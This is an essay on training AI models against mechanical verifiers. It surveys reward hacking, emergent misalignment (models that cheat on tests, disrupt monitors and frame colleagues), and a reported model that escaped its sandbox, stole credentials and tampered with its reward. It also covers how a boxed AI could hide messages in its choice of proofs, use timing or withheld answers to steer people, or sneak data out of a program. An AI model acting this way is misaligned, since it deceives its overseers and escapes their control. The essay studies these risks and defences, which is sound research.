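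Some lists were phrased as rules, for example "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training may favour concealment. That seems too strong, since a plain list earns the same reward from the verifier as one phrased as a rule. The phrasing may only reflect the instruction to answer with a rule. A person skimming the answer could still mistake the list for a rule.

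The two studies are consistent if the effect of an error depends on whether it can be reused. Listing the labels works on every train problem, and it is most useful when the real rule is hard to find. Zhang's wrong programs shared no such trick. Models also differ in how readily they generalise from one trick to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used others more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked.

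### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer who sees rewards rising cannot tell from the training run alone whether exploits are causing the increase. This holds even if the developer has a complete record of every prompt, answer, verdict and change to the model's weights. They assume that the verifier stays the same, that it never rejects a correct answer, and that the record contains no other information about which answers are correct.

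The sorting example shows why this is not enough. A function that drops repeated numbers is correct if the user's lists never contain repeats, but it is an accepted error if they do. The three tests return the same verdicts in both cases, so the model trains in the same way and the records are identical. Any alarm calculated from the record therefore goes off in both cases or in neither, and is wrong in one of them.

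Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help to find them. The sorting function that drops repeats is wrong for a user who wants every number kept, but for a user who wants each number listed only once, it is correct and the ordinary sort is wrong. The record is the same in both cases, so no automatic correction based on it can guarantee to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. A correction that reduces errors for one user reduces correct answers for the other. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour has the same limitation.

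These proofs rule out guarantees that hold for every possible meaning of "correct", but some monitors may still work in practice. A reviewer who knows what people normally mean by sorting has information that the record lacks, and can use it to dismiss the odd cases. The language model that caught cheating by reading code in the EvilGenie study had that advantage.

### Auditing some of the answers

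The developer can also audit accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. In the scheme that Moya and colleagues propose, training then pushes the model away from the errors that the audits found. Before doing so, the algorithm removes any part of this push that would change how fast the pass rate rises. Any probability the errors lose must then go to correct answers, since those are the only other answers that pass.

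The proof that this works assumes idealised training in infinitely small steps. It also assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model still produces, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for those errors.

The researchers tested the scheme under less ideal conditions. A small language model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could easily pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

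A quarter was probably enough because the errors had a common source, so auditing one revealed a lot about the rest. Errors as varied as Zhang's might need many more audits. The labels in this experiment were also perfect, because a program could check the whole sequence. Where no program can, the auditor has to be a person or a language model, and once its opinion affects training, the model can again gain from persuading it. Egashira and colleagues found a further limit when they used a perfect verifier on some of the training steps. Every tenth step was enough to overcome the milder flaws, but the "python" flaw required every second step. In most cases the model kept using the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

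### From cheating tests to framing a colleague

Learning an exploit might also change how a model behaves outside the task. When narrow training leads to misconduct in unrelated situations, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported a case in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic's researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to those tasks. Training on the documents alone did not have this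 effect.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. Their programming tasks could be beaten by three cheats, and they used six evaluations of misconduct adapted from Anthropic's. In the prompt version they described the cheats but told the model not to use them. Most of the models learned to cheat anyway. These are some of the runs with the most misconduct:

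| Model and source of knowledge | Average over six evaluations | Disrupted a monitor | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |

The replication produced cheating more consistently than other misconduct. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, learned to cheat from the prompt, but its other behaviour changed little. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from documents alone. After learning to cheat from documents, Olmo 32B behaved clearly worse than a copy trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear because its comparison copy had also become slightly worse. In two of the four models, unlike in Anthropic's experiment, reading the documents raised the misconduct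 score before any reinforcement learning, so some of the effect may come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

Even so, the high rates for framing a colleague matter for the argument about mechanical judges. A language model that learns nothing about people from exploiting tests still knows a good deal about deceiving them from its training text. Cheating may make it more willing to use that knowledge. A judge that nobody can persuade doesn't prevent this if the model can cheat it in other ways.

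A later Anthropic paper, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), suggests that the problem does not disappear in stronger models. The researchers trained a model of the Opus class, one of the company's larger sizes, on many production tasks vulnerable to cheating. They consider this a plausible picture of ordinary training without their usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Much of this was still an attempt to pass, by more drastic means, but the model also repeatedly tried to get around the monitoring meant to keep it safe in use.

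Zhang's wrong programs might be less dangerous in this respect, because nothing about an honest mistake indicates to the model that it is cheating. Anthropic's 2025 study gave some support to the idea that how the model interprets the act matters. When the training instructions permitted exploiting the tests, the model still cheated, but the cheating spread less to other behaviour. Researchers call the use of such instructions inoculation prompting. On this account, a model that cheats with permission has no reason to learn that it is a system that breaks rules.

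Attempts to build on this have had mixed results. A reader of the post by Golechha and colleagues pointed out that in their version, the prompt asking the model to cheat produced the highest average misconduct. This seems to contradict Anthropic's result, though the margins of error were wide. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether the same message would work as background knowledge instead of as an instruction. It trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploiting tests as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded the model for cheating on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the misconduct from spreading.

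## What an accepted output can still do to people

Even if a verifier checks the right property and never passes an output that lacks it, the output can affect people in ways the verifier didn't check. People read accepted proofs, run accepted programs and build on both. A valid proof can contain a misleading comment, and a program that sorts correctly can also do other things. The author's remaining influence over people depends on how much of the output reaches them, which in the most extreme design is a single bit.

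### A proof that nobody reads

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a short dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Alice proposes ever safer ways to question a powerful AI whose goals may be hostile, and Bob finds a fault in each. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then cuts its answers down to a few bits, then asks only which of two policies is better. Bob still objects, because an AI with the wrong goals could name whichever policy leads to the future it prefers. Alice's last design works like this:

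1. People choose a theorem and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics.
2. The sealed-off AI looks for a proof and submits it to a proof checker.
3. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not.
4. Thermite destroys the checker, and the proof with it, before anyone can read it.

Bob agrees that this might actually work. He doesn't spell out why, but it can't just be that the answer is short, since the question about policies also had a one-bit answer. The difference is that the AI could give either answer to that question and nobody could check it. Here it can produce a 1 only by proving the theorem, and whether the theorem has a proof was settled before anyone switched the AI on. The AI can fail to deliver a proof, but it can't lie or flatter. (Bob's next complaint is that the system is useless, which depends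 on what tasks people have for it.)

The design applies to more than theorems. A commenter on the dialogue points out that the box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Many practical search problems can be written as such formulas.

Mathematicians can already get fairly close to this arrangement. Someone who only wants to know that a theorem is true can run several checkers on the exported proof, on a separate machine, and delete the file unread. Lean suits this well because it treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so later theorems don't depend on which proof the AI wrote. But mathematicians usually want to read a proof to learn something from it, and a company that orders a program wants to run it.

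### Ten bits of choice

When people receive the output itself, the AI can choose what they see from all the outputs that the verifier would accept. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) imagines people asking a hostile genie in a bottle for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof might be valid and still contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence.

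If the verifier accepts *N* different outputs, picking one of them conveys up to log₂ *N* bits. With 1,024 acceptable outputs, that is 10 bits, because 1,024 = 2^10. A sorting function has at least 1,024 correct versions if it contains ten places where a programmer can write the same step in two ways, such as `i = i + 1` or `i += 1`.

Longer proofs can hide far more text. If the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem allowed one free either-or choice in every ten lines, its author could encode 1.3 million bits. At eight bits per character, that is about 160,000 characters, or some 27,000 English words. An author who wanted people to read the text could put it in comments, which the checker ignores.

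These figures are upper limits on control, and they don't measure harm. Most readers will never decode a message hidden in the spelling of a program, but a single harmful output among the 1,024 is enough for an AI that is looking for it. An author choosing at random would pick that output about once in a thousand times.

Some tasks leave an AI no choice about what a correct output contains. The list 3, 1, 2, for example, has only one correct sorted version. An AI that has to return a sorting function instead has a good deal of control over its output, because many different functions sort correctly.

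Alongside the counterfactual Oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "low-bandwidth Oracle" that limits this choice directly. It must pick from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as all messages shorter than the shortest one they think could do harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against combining such answers carelessly. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each picks from 32 safe messages, but together they can form 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has judged safe. If people can only score the two halves together, each Oracle can supply half of a harmful message. This problem doesn't arise if people can verify the first half, reward it and shut that Oracle down before asking for the second.

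The information an author can encode by choosing among acceptable proofs also adds up across a collection. With ten lemmas that each have 1,024 acceptable proofs, the author can encode up to 100 bits, even though the checker has accepted each proof separately.

### Asking for the first answer

When a problem has several solutions, an AI can influence people by choosing which one to provide. People can remove that choice by accepting only one answer, for example the shortest solution and, among equally short ones, the alphabetically first. The idea goes back to Christiano's genie, which built on his slightly earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. There he suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program without being able to read the program or its results. An automatic test, running under the same encryption, examines the AI's output,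 and people decrypt the output only if it passes. Christiano acknowledged that such encryption was very inefficient and that the AI could still influence people through its choice of solution.

His follow-up extracts a solution through yes-or-no questions, with a new genie for each. A filter reports "yes" only if the genie hands it a valid solution that meets the stated condition. Suppose that the shortest solutions to some problem are the strings 0110, 1011 and 1101. With honest genies, the questions go like this:

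| Is there a solution that... | Report | What people now know |
|---|---|---|
| has length 1, 2 or 3? (asked in turn) | no | it is longer than 3 |
| has length 4? | yes | it has length 4 |
| has length 4 and begins with 0? | yes | 0 |
| has length 4 and begins with 00? | no | 01 |
| has length 4 and begins with 010? | no | 011 |
| is 0110? | yes | 0110 |

People end up with 0110, which no genie chose. They don't have to trust a "yes", because the filter has checked a solution, but a "no" means only that no solution arrived. If a genie withholds 0110 when asked for a solution beginning with 0, people move on to strings beginning with 1 and arrive at 1011. One more false "no" leads them to 1101. By withholding solutions, the genies can regain all the control over the choice that the procedure was meant to remove.

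The procedure takes about two questions for each bit of the solution. Christiano also sketched a faster version, which adds random constraints that each rule out about half of the candidates. Ten constraints reduce 1,024 solutions to about one. A genie can then safely hand over the complete solution, because only one satisfies all the constraints. He estimated that a proof a trillion symbols long would take about 80 questions. But finding the right number of constraints also depends on honest answers.

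Christiano hoped to secure honesty with rewards. A genie that provides a solution goes free in a world from which it can't reach people, and one that fails is destroyed. A genie that cares about its own fate above everything else therefore never gains by falsely answering "no". Readers objected that genies in the same position might predict one another's behaviour and coordinate without communicating. They could all refuse, for example, to provide any proof that lacked a certain harmful message. Christiano replied that each would be sacrificing itself for nothing. One reader then suggested that the genies might commit to cooperating before they knew which of them would have to sacrifice itself. Christiano later added a note to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

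The scheme failed because a "no" depended on what the genies wanted, not because of a weakness in his checker. The scheme was meant to produce useful answers without anyone having to know what the genies wanted.

### Proving that nothing smaller exists

The alternative is to demand a proof of every "no", which is much harder than proving a "yes". One solution is enough to show that a solution exists, but proving that no smaller solution exists means ruling out every smaller candidate. There are about 2 × 10^90 strings of 300 bits, so nobody can try them all. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* that written proofs of such claims may run to petabytes for hard logical formulas.

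In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a much more powerful but untrusted prover instead of reading a long written proof, and it picks its questions partly at random. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover says.

A small example shows how random questions catch a false claim that something doesn't exist. The formula "*x* and not *y*", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, has one solution, *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, but a dishonest prover claims that it has none.

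1. The verifier turns the formula into arithmetic by writing "not *y*" as 1 − *y* and "and" as multiplication. The result, *x*(1 − *y*), is 1 for a solution and 0 for the other three combinations. Adding up all four values therefore counts the solutions, and the prover claims that the total is 0.
2. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of *y*, as a function of *x*. The true sum is *x*(1 − 0) + *x*(1 − 1) = *x*. Its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends a false function instead, say 0 for every *x*.
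3. The verifier now picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of *x*. According to the prover, the sum there is 0.
4. The verifier works out the sum itself: 37(1 − 0) + 37(1 − 1) = 37. The two figures disagree, so it rejects the claim.

The prover had to commit to a function before it knew which number the verifier would pick. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line can match the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers. This remains true when the verifier does its arithmetic with remainders after division by 101, because 101 is prime. A false claim therefore goes undetected with a probability of at most 1/101, and real protocols use much larger primes. Checking all four combinations would be simpler with two variables, but for 300 variables a protocol of this kind takes about 300 rounds, one per variable, instead of 2^300 checks.

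Computer scientists have proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Finding the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions is such a problem, because a computer can try the candidates one by one and reuse the same memory.

For a long time nobody used these protocols, because the standard provers enumerated every possibility. Couillard and colleagues built a tool whose prover does only a constant factor more work than the ordinary algorithm it is based on. The verifier's running time was negligible and its chance of error was at most one in 10 billion. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), by Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, extended the approach to a more compact kind of proof. Its verifier was several orders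 of magnitude faster than a conventional checker on formulas with up to 250 variables, while the provers did about 150 times the work of an ordinary solver. But the protocol needs either two provers that can't exchange information or one that is trusted to answer certain questions without regard to earlier ones. A verifier can't check either condition, so Czerner and colleagues consider such protocols unsuitable where security is needed. That makes two copies of a hostile AI unsuitable as provers.

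The bigger obstacle is that the prover must first know that no shorter proof exists. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 is surely not the shortest, and an AI able to find it may be unable to find the shortest one, let alone rule out every proof shorter than that. Christiano made the same point about people in 2010. He expected that a hundred clever people could prove the hypothesis in a century, but he didn't expect them to be able to show that their proof was the shortest.

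Interactive proofs are also harder to apply to tasks that depend on people. *How to Avoid Debate* explains that earlier single-prover results no longer hold when the computation has to consult human judgement or an outside database. It offers new protocols for some of these cases, such as when a small share of wrong consultations wouldn't change the result.

So unique answers are realistic for small problems and those with only one correct answer. For large outputs, people can at least reduce the number of choices the AI makes. A program that deletes comments, renames variables in a fixed order and rewrites each step in a standard form would remove all ten either-or choices from the sorting function, but the AI would still choose the sorting method.

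### Silence, timing and the choice of theorem

Even when a system outputs only one bit per theorem, the AI can choose whether to supply a proof. Suppose people submit ten theorems, each stating that a different reactor design is safe, and the AI could prove them all. By choosing which proofs to withhold, it can produce any of 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of verdicts, which amounts to ten bits. It could submit only the proof for the design it prefers, leaving the others without a safety proof, and no false statement would be accepted.

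Interactive proofs don't solve this, because the AI can refuse to take part in them too, and a refusal looks the same as a failure to find the answer. People could fix their list of questions in advance so that one verdict can't affect what they ask next, but the verdicts would still affect what they built. They could also ask several different AIs the same question, which helps if at least one answers, but Christiano's readers worried that all of them might hold back.

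An AI without a goal about the world has no reason to withhold anything. If training rewards the model for each accepted proof and has given it no other aim, withholding a proof only reduces its reward. The danger is a model that has picked up a goal about the world somewhere else.

When an answer arrives can also carry a message. If the AI can submit its proof during any one of 1,024 seconds and people see when the verdict appears, its choice of second conveys another ten bits. Christiano's remedy is for the filter to accept proofs only during the first ten minutes and always report after exactly ten minutes. Computers also give off heat and radio waves, and *FHE Can't Save Us* argues that for a sufficiently advanced system, containment has to cover these leaks too.

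Letting the AI choose the theorem is probably a larger gap in practice than any of these, because people increasingly want AI to suggest what to prove. When Alice proposes this in the dialogue, Bob becomes worried again. He imagines the AI outlining a new framework for building AI, with a proof of something about it. The theorem could be true and the framework could still hide a trick that lets the AI take over. By choosing one of 1,024 true theorems, the AI conveys ten bits even if nobody sees the proof. People also have to read the statement and decide what it means, and formal statements are easy to misunderstand.

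### A sorting function that also sends the list

A proof affects people only if they read it or rely on it, but a program acts when they run it. A sorting function could always return the right list and also send a copy to a stranger's server. It would pass every test that compares the returned list with the expected one. A proof that the function always returns the sorted list might not rule out sending the copy either, unless the formal statement also covered the function's other effects.

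Coding agents routinely add things nobody asked for. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined patches by 18 models and found that the extras were mostly tests on one benchmark and mostly code on another. Many of these additions are useful. The tests that agents added caught 68.1% of 1,962 small bugs the researchers planted in patched programs, while the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

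Other additions do harm. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes agents whose code passed the basic checks but failed the task's security purpose. Some of the flaws were in extra files the agents generated, such as configuration files and build scripts. The surrounding login code was often correct, which made the flaws easy to overlook.

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how often code that passes functional tests is insecure. Its 450 task descriptions call for working software without mentioning security, but hidden tests check both. Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%. Even if it passed the functional tests on only 73.6% of tasks, about two-thirds of its working solutions were insecure.

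Most of these flaws are presumably oversights, and they are not evidence that a model planted something to influence people. But a test that accepts so many accidental vulnerabilities would also accept deliberate ones, and an author that wanted to include one would have many kinds to choose from.

Adding tests helps, such as one that fails any sorting function that opens a network connection, but restricting what the program can do is more reliable. People can run the function in a sandbox that lets out only a list, and have a small checker confirm each time that the list is in order and contains exactly the original numbers. Only one list passes for any given input, so users get the same result whoever wrote the function and whatever else it tries to do. The function could still withhold its output by crashing, or control the timing by running slowly on purpose. Much useful software also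 has to open files, send messages or show people text, and would be useless in a sandbox that prevented this.

### No reason to influence people, or no means

Armstrong and O'Rourke's two Oracles protect people in different ways. The counterfactual Oracle can write answers of any length, and one could mislead a reader, but the Oracle has no incentive to mislead because its reward doesn't depend on how readers respond. The low-bandwidth Oracle may have a strong incentive to manipulate people, but it can send only the answers on its list.

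When a model is trained against a mechanical verifier, its reward doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the output, as with the counterfactual Oracle. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to influence people, but the output can still influence them, as the flattering comment above the sorting function could.

Like the low-bandwidth Oracle, single-bit verdicts, unique answers and sandboxes limit what can reach people, even if the model was deliberately trained to manipulate them. A developer who trains a model against a proof checker avoids rewarding persuasion, but does nothing to restrict it if they then publish the model's proofs along with its own explanations of them.

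## Which valuable tasks can be judged mechanically

Training against a mechanical verifier can avoid rewarding persuasion, but only on tasks that a program can judge. Sorting a list is one, and writing to a grieving friend is not. Four conditions help to place the work in between:

1. People can write down the criterion before they see the output.
2. The criterion concerns the output itself, not what happens after someone uses it.
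3. People can afford to check as many outputs as they need to.
4. An output that meets the criterion has most of what people value in the task.

The sorting function meets all four conditions fairly well. Its criterion fits in one sentence (the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers in the input), and a program can check any result in a fraction of a second. A joke fails the first condition, because people recognise a funny joke when they hear it but can't write down the rule beforehand. A spelling check on an essay is precise and takes little computation, but it leaves out nearly everything that makes an essay good.

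The condition about later effects is easy to overlook because programs can measure many effects precisely. Suppose a developer rewards a model for each sale its advertisement brings in. The program that counts the sales cannot be persuaded, but the model earns its reward by influencing customers, so this setup rewards persuasion as directly as a human judge would.

Whether people can afford a check often depends on the method, since a formal proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test.

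Applied to some typical tasks, the conditions give roughly this picture:

| Task | Criterion written beforehand | Concerns only the output | Affordable to check | Leaves little out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Rebuild a game's source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Fix a bug in a shared project | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Have a robot put a cup on a shelf | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly |
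| Advise someone on when to sell a home | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Choose a company's strategy | No | No | No | No |

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Suppose a bookkeeper has 60 invoices and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly $1 million. There are 2^60 possible selections, about 1.2 × 10^18. A computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 36 years to try them all. Much faster methods exist, but their running time also grows quickly with the number of invoices. Checking a proposed selection, however, takes at most 59 additions.

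Yes-or-no questions like this one belong to a class called NP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, which means the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Here the certificate is the list of chosen invoices.

In a suitable proof system, "Does this theorem have a proof of at most a million symbols?" is a question of the same kind, and the proof is the certificate. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a proof system with a checker of only 300 lines of Python. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the permitted length, but the checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof it receives. A small, simple program can therefore check the work of an AI far more capable than the AI's owners.

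The argument assumes that somebody has already written the checking program. No such program exists for "which of these two jobs should I take?", so the question isn't in NP or any similar complexity class. A cleverer AI could search for answers better, but the question would still lack a criterion for judging them. People can always invent a criterion, such as "take the job with the higher salary". The answer is then trivial to check, but it ignores the colleagues, the commute and the work itself.

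### Theorems, algorithms and rebuilt games

Theorem proving comes closest to meeting all four conditions, provided that the formal statement is faithful. According to OpenAI's *Milestone* page, one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem in May 2026 by disproving a conjecture that had guided work on it. The problem is to determine how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. People had set this question 80 years earlier, so the model could not affect what counted as success.

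Algorithms with proved bounds are almost as suitable, because the bound is a theorem. But whether the theorem captures what people value depends on who wants it. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented a faster method, first found by an Anthropic model, for deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The number of steps for *n* numbers falls from about *n*^2 to about *n*^1.9992. For a million numbers, the saving is a factor of

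1,000,000^0.0008 ≈ 1.01,

or about 1%, before any extra overhead. Theorists had assumed that no such improvement existed and had built other results on that assumption, so for them the proof is what mattered. A programmer who wants a faster program gets next to nothing, although the proof is just as valid.

Software is well suited to mechanical judging when a precise reference already exists. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically check their result against the original. The original program serves as the specification, so no one has to write one.

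Even here, the check doesn't cover everything people value. Source code can reproduce a game perfectly and still be unpleasant to read. Some volunteers also valued rebuilding a game together. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reports that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

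A reference also makes it possible to reward improvement. In 18 of their benchmark's tasks, Zeng and colleagues ask agents to speed up parts of real software libraries. The reward for each step is

*r* = *c* × *v*,

where *c* is 1 if the library's outputs remain correct and *v* is 1 if the new code runs faster than the reference solution. Since both factors must be 1, an agent gains nothing from a fast routine that gives wrong results, or from a correct one that is slow. In 16 of the 18 tasks the outputs have to match the original's bit for bit.

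### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers would merge

Most software has no finished original to match. A patch to an open-source project has to fix the reported problem and also suit the people who will maintain the code for years. METR compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), where "PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to a project.

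Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

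After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and about half of the patches that passed would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many patches of the first two kinds. Badly written code is harder to test for. A program can flag a line that is too long, but whether the next maintainer will understand a function depends on that maintainer.

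OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives one reason a project's tests make a poor general standard. Contributors write them to validate one change, not to define what any good solution must do. Such tests can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient, though METR found little sign of excessive strictness in its sample. For 27 problems, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems.

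These numbers probably understate what agents could do, because each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality. But this kind of gap between test results and code quality should remain with newer models, because a test suite that doesn't measure readability won't reward a stronger model for it.

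Maintainers also approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so their judgement is hardly a fixed standard. Rewarding a model for merged patches would capture more of what people value than rewarding it for passed tests, but it would also give the model a reason to write reassuring descriptions of its patches. Developers must therefore either leave out some of what people value or rely on a judge that can be persuaded. They can at least limit that reliance by using tests for behaviour and asking people only about the rest.

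### Advice, care and most writing

Professional advice often contains a part that a program can check. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data and evaluations, describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. A program can check whether she would have lived there for at least two of the five years before each sale date, as she must to exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax.

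An AI agent correctly answered that a seller would satisfy the residence rule on either date. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale were delayed for long. A program that compared the agent's answer with an answer key would have passed it.

Somebody who knows about the deadline can add it to the key, but the next client's overlooked problem will be different, and noticing it is much of what a good adviser is paid for. Evaluations of professional work therefore tend to rely on experts. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. METR suspects that scores on a related benchmark, GDPval-AA, exaggerate models' usefulness in the same way SWE-bench scores do.

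Everyday tasks also mix the two kinds of judgement. OpenAI's *LifeVal* measures how well AI helps people with jobs such as finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork. A program could check whether a nursery has a place on Tuesdays and fits the family's budget, but not whether the child would be happy there.

Some of the value of care comes from who provides it rather than from the output. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists reasons why people may remain essential in a job that AI could technically do, including that customers want human contact and institutions need a person to hold accountable. The same comforting words can mean more from a friend than from a program, and inspecting the words will not reveal the difference.

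Business strategy can't be judged mechanically either, but for a different reason. A company that enters a new market sees the results years later, but it never learns what would have happened if it hadn't entered, so even a patient and honest judge couldn't score the decision with confidence.

The purpose of most writing is to affect the reader. An appeal for donations succeeds if people give, and a history book succeeds if readers come to understand the period. Persuasion in the broad sense is therefore part of the task, and a reward that doesn't depend on readers' responses can't measure whether the writing succeeds. A developer can mechanically check only side conditions, such as whether every quotation in the history book matches its source.

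### Checkable and hard-to-score tasks in late 2026

If training works best where a program can supply the reward, models should be strongest on checkable work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results on this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

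METR also gave models tasks without an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving on these tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before.

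These results are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap. The task with philosophical arguments also shows how a judgement can be made to look mechanical. METR's (2026) evaluation of Opus 5.5 used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. A program can compare a model's scores with those ratings, but the ratings are still opinions. A model trained on them would learn to predict what the raters found convincing, including their mistakes.

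Several findings fit the idea that ease of checking drives progress. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories have targeted and where automatic checking is easy. But *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched records of AI agents at work for task properties that would explain why agents are so much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of the proposed explanations. It attributes this mostly to the method and the data, so the result leaves the idea open.

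A task that can be checked mechanically can still be hard. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how its own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, even though a programmer can measure the speed and output of inference code.

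*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that evaluations of hard-to-score work need compromises, such as imperfect language models as judges, and supposes that most people rely instead on their daily experience of using the models. A persuasive model can mislead these users. If a model became better at sounding insightful, many would think it had become more insightful, and they would have no independent score to correct that impression.

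### Proofs that an action is safe

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extend mechanical checking from an AI's outputs to its actions. Before taking a risky action, an AI would have to supply a formal proof that the action meets safety requirements. Secure hardware would check the proof and block the action if the proof was missing or invalid. They call a rule enforced this way a "provable contract". Without a valid proof, a DNA synthesis machine would make nothing, a drone would not take off, and a data centre's chips would not run the program.

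Mechanical proof checking is attractive because the check does not depend on the AI's motives. The AI has to find the proof, while people write the requirements with help from AI.

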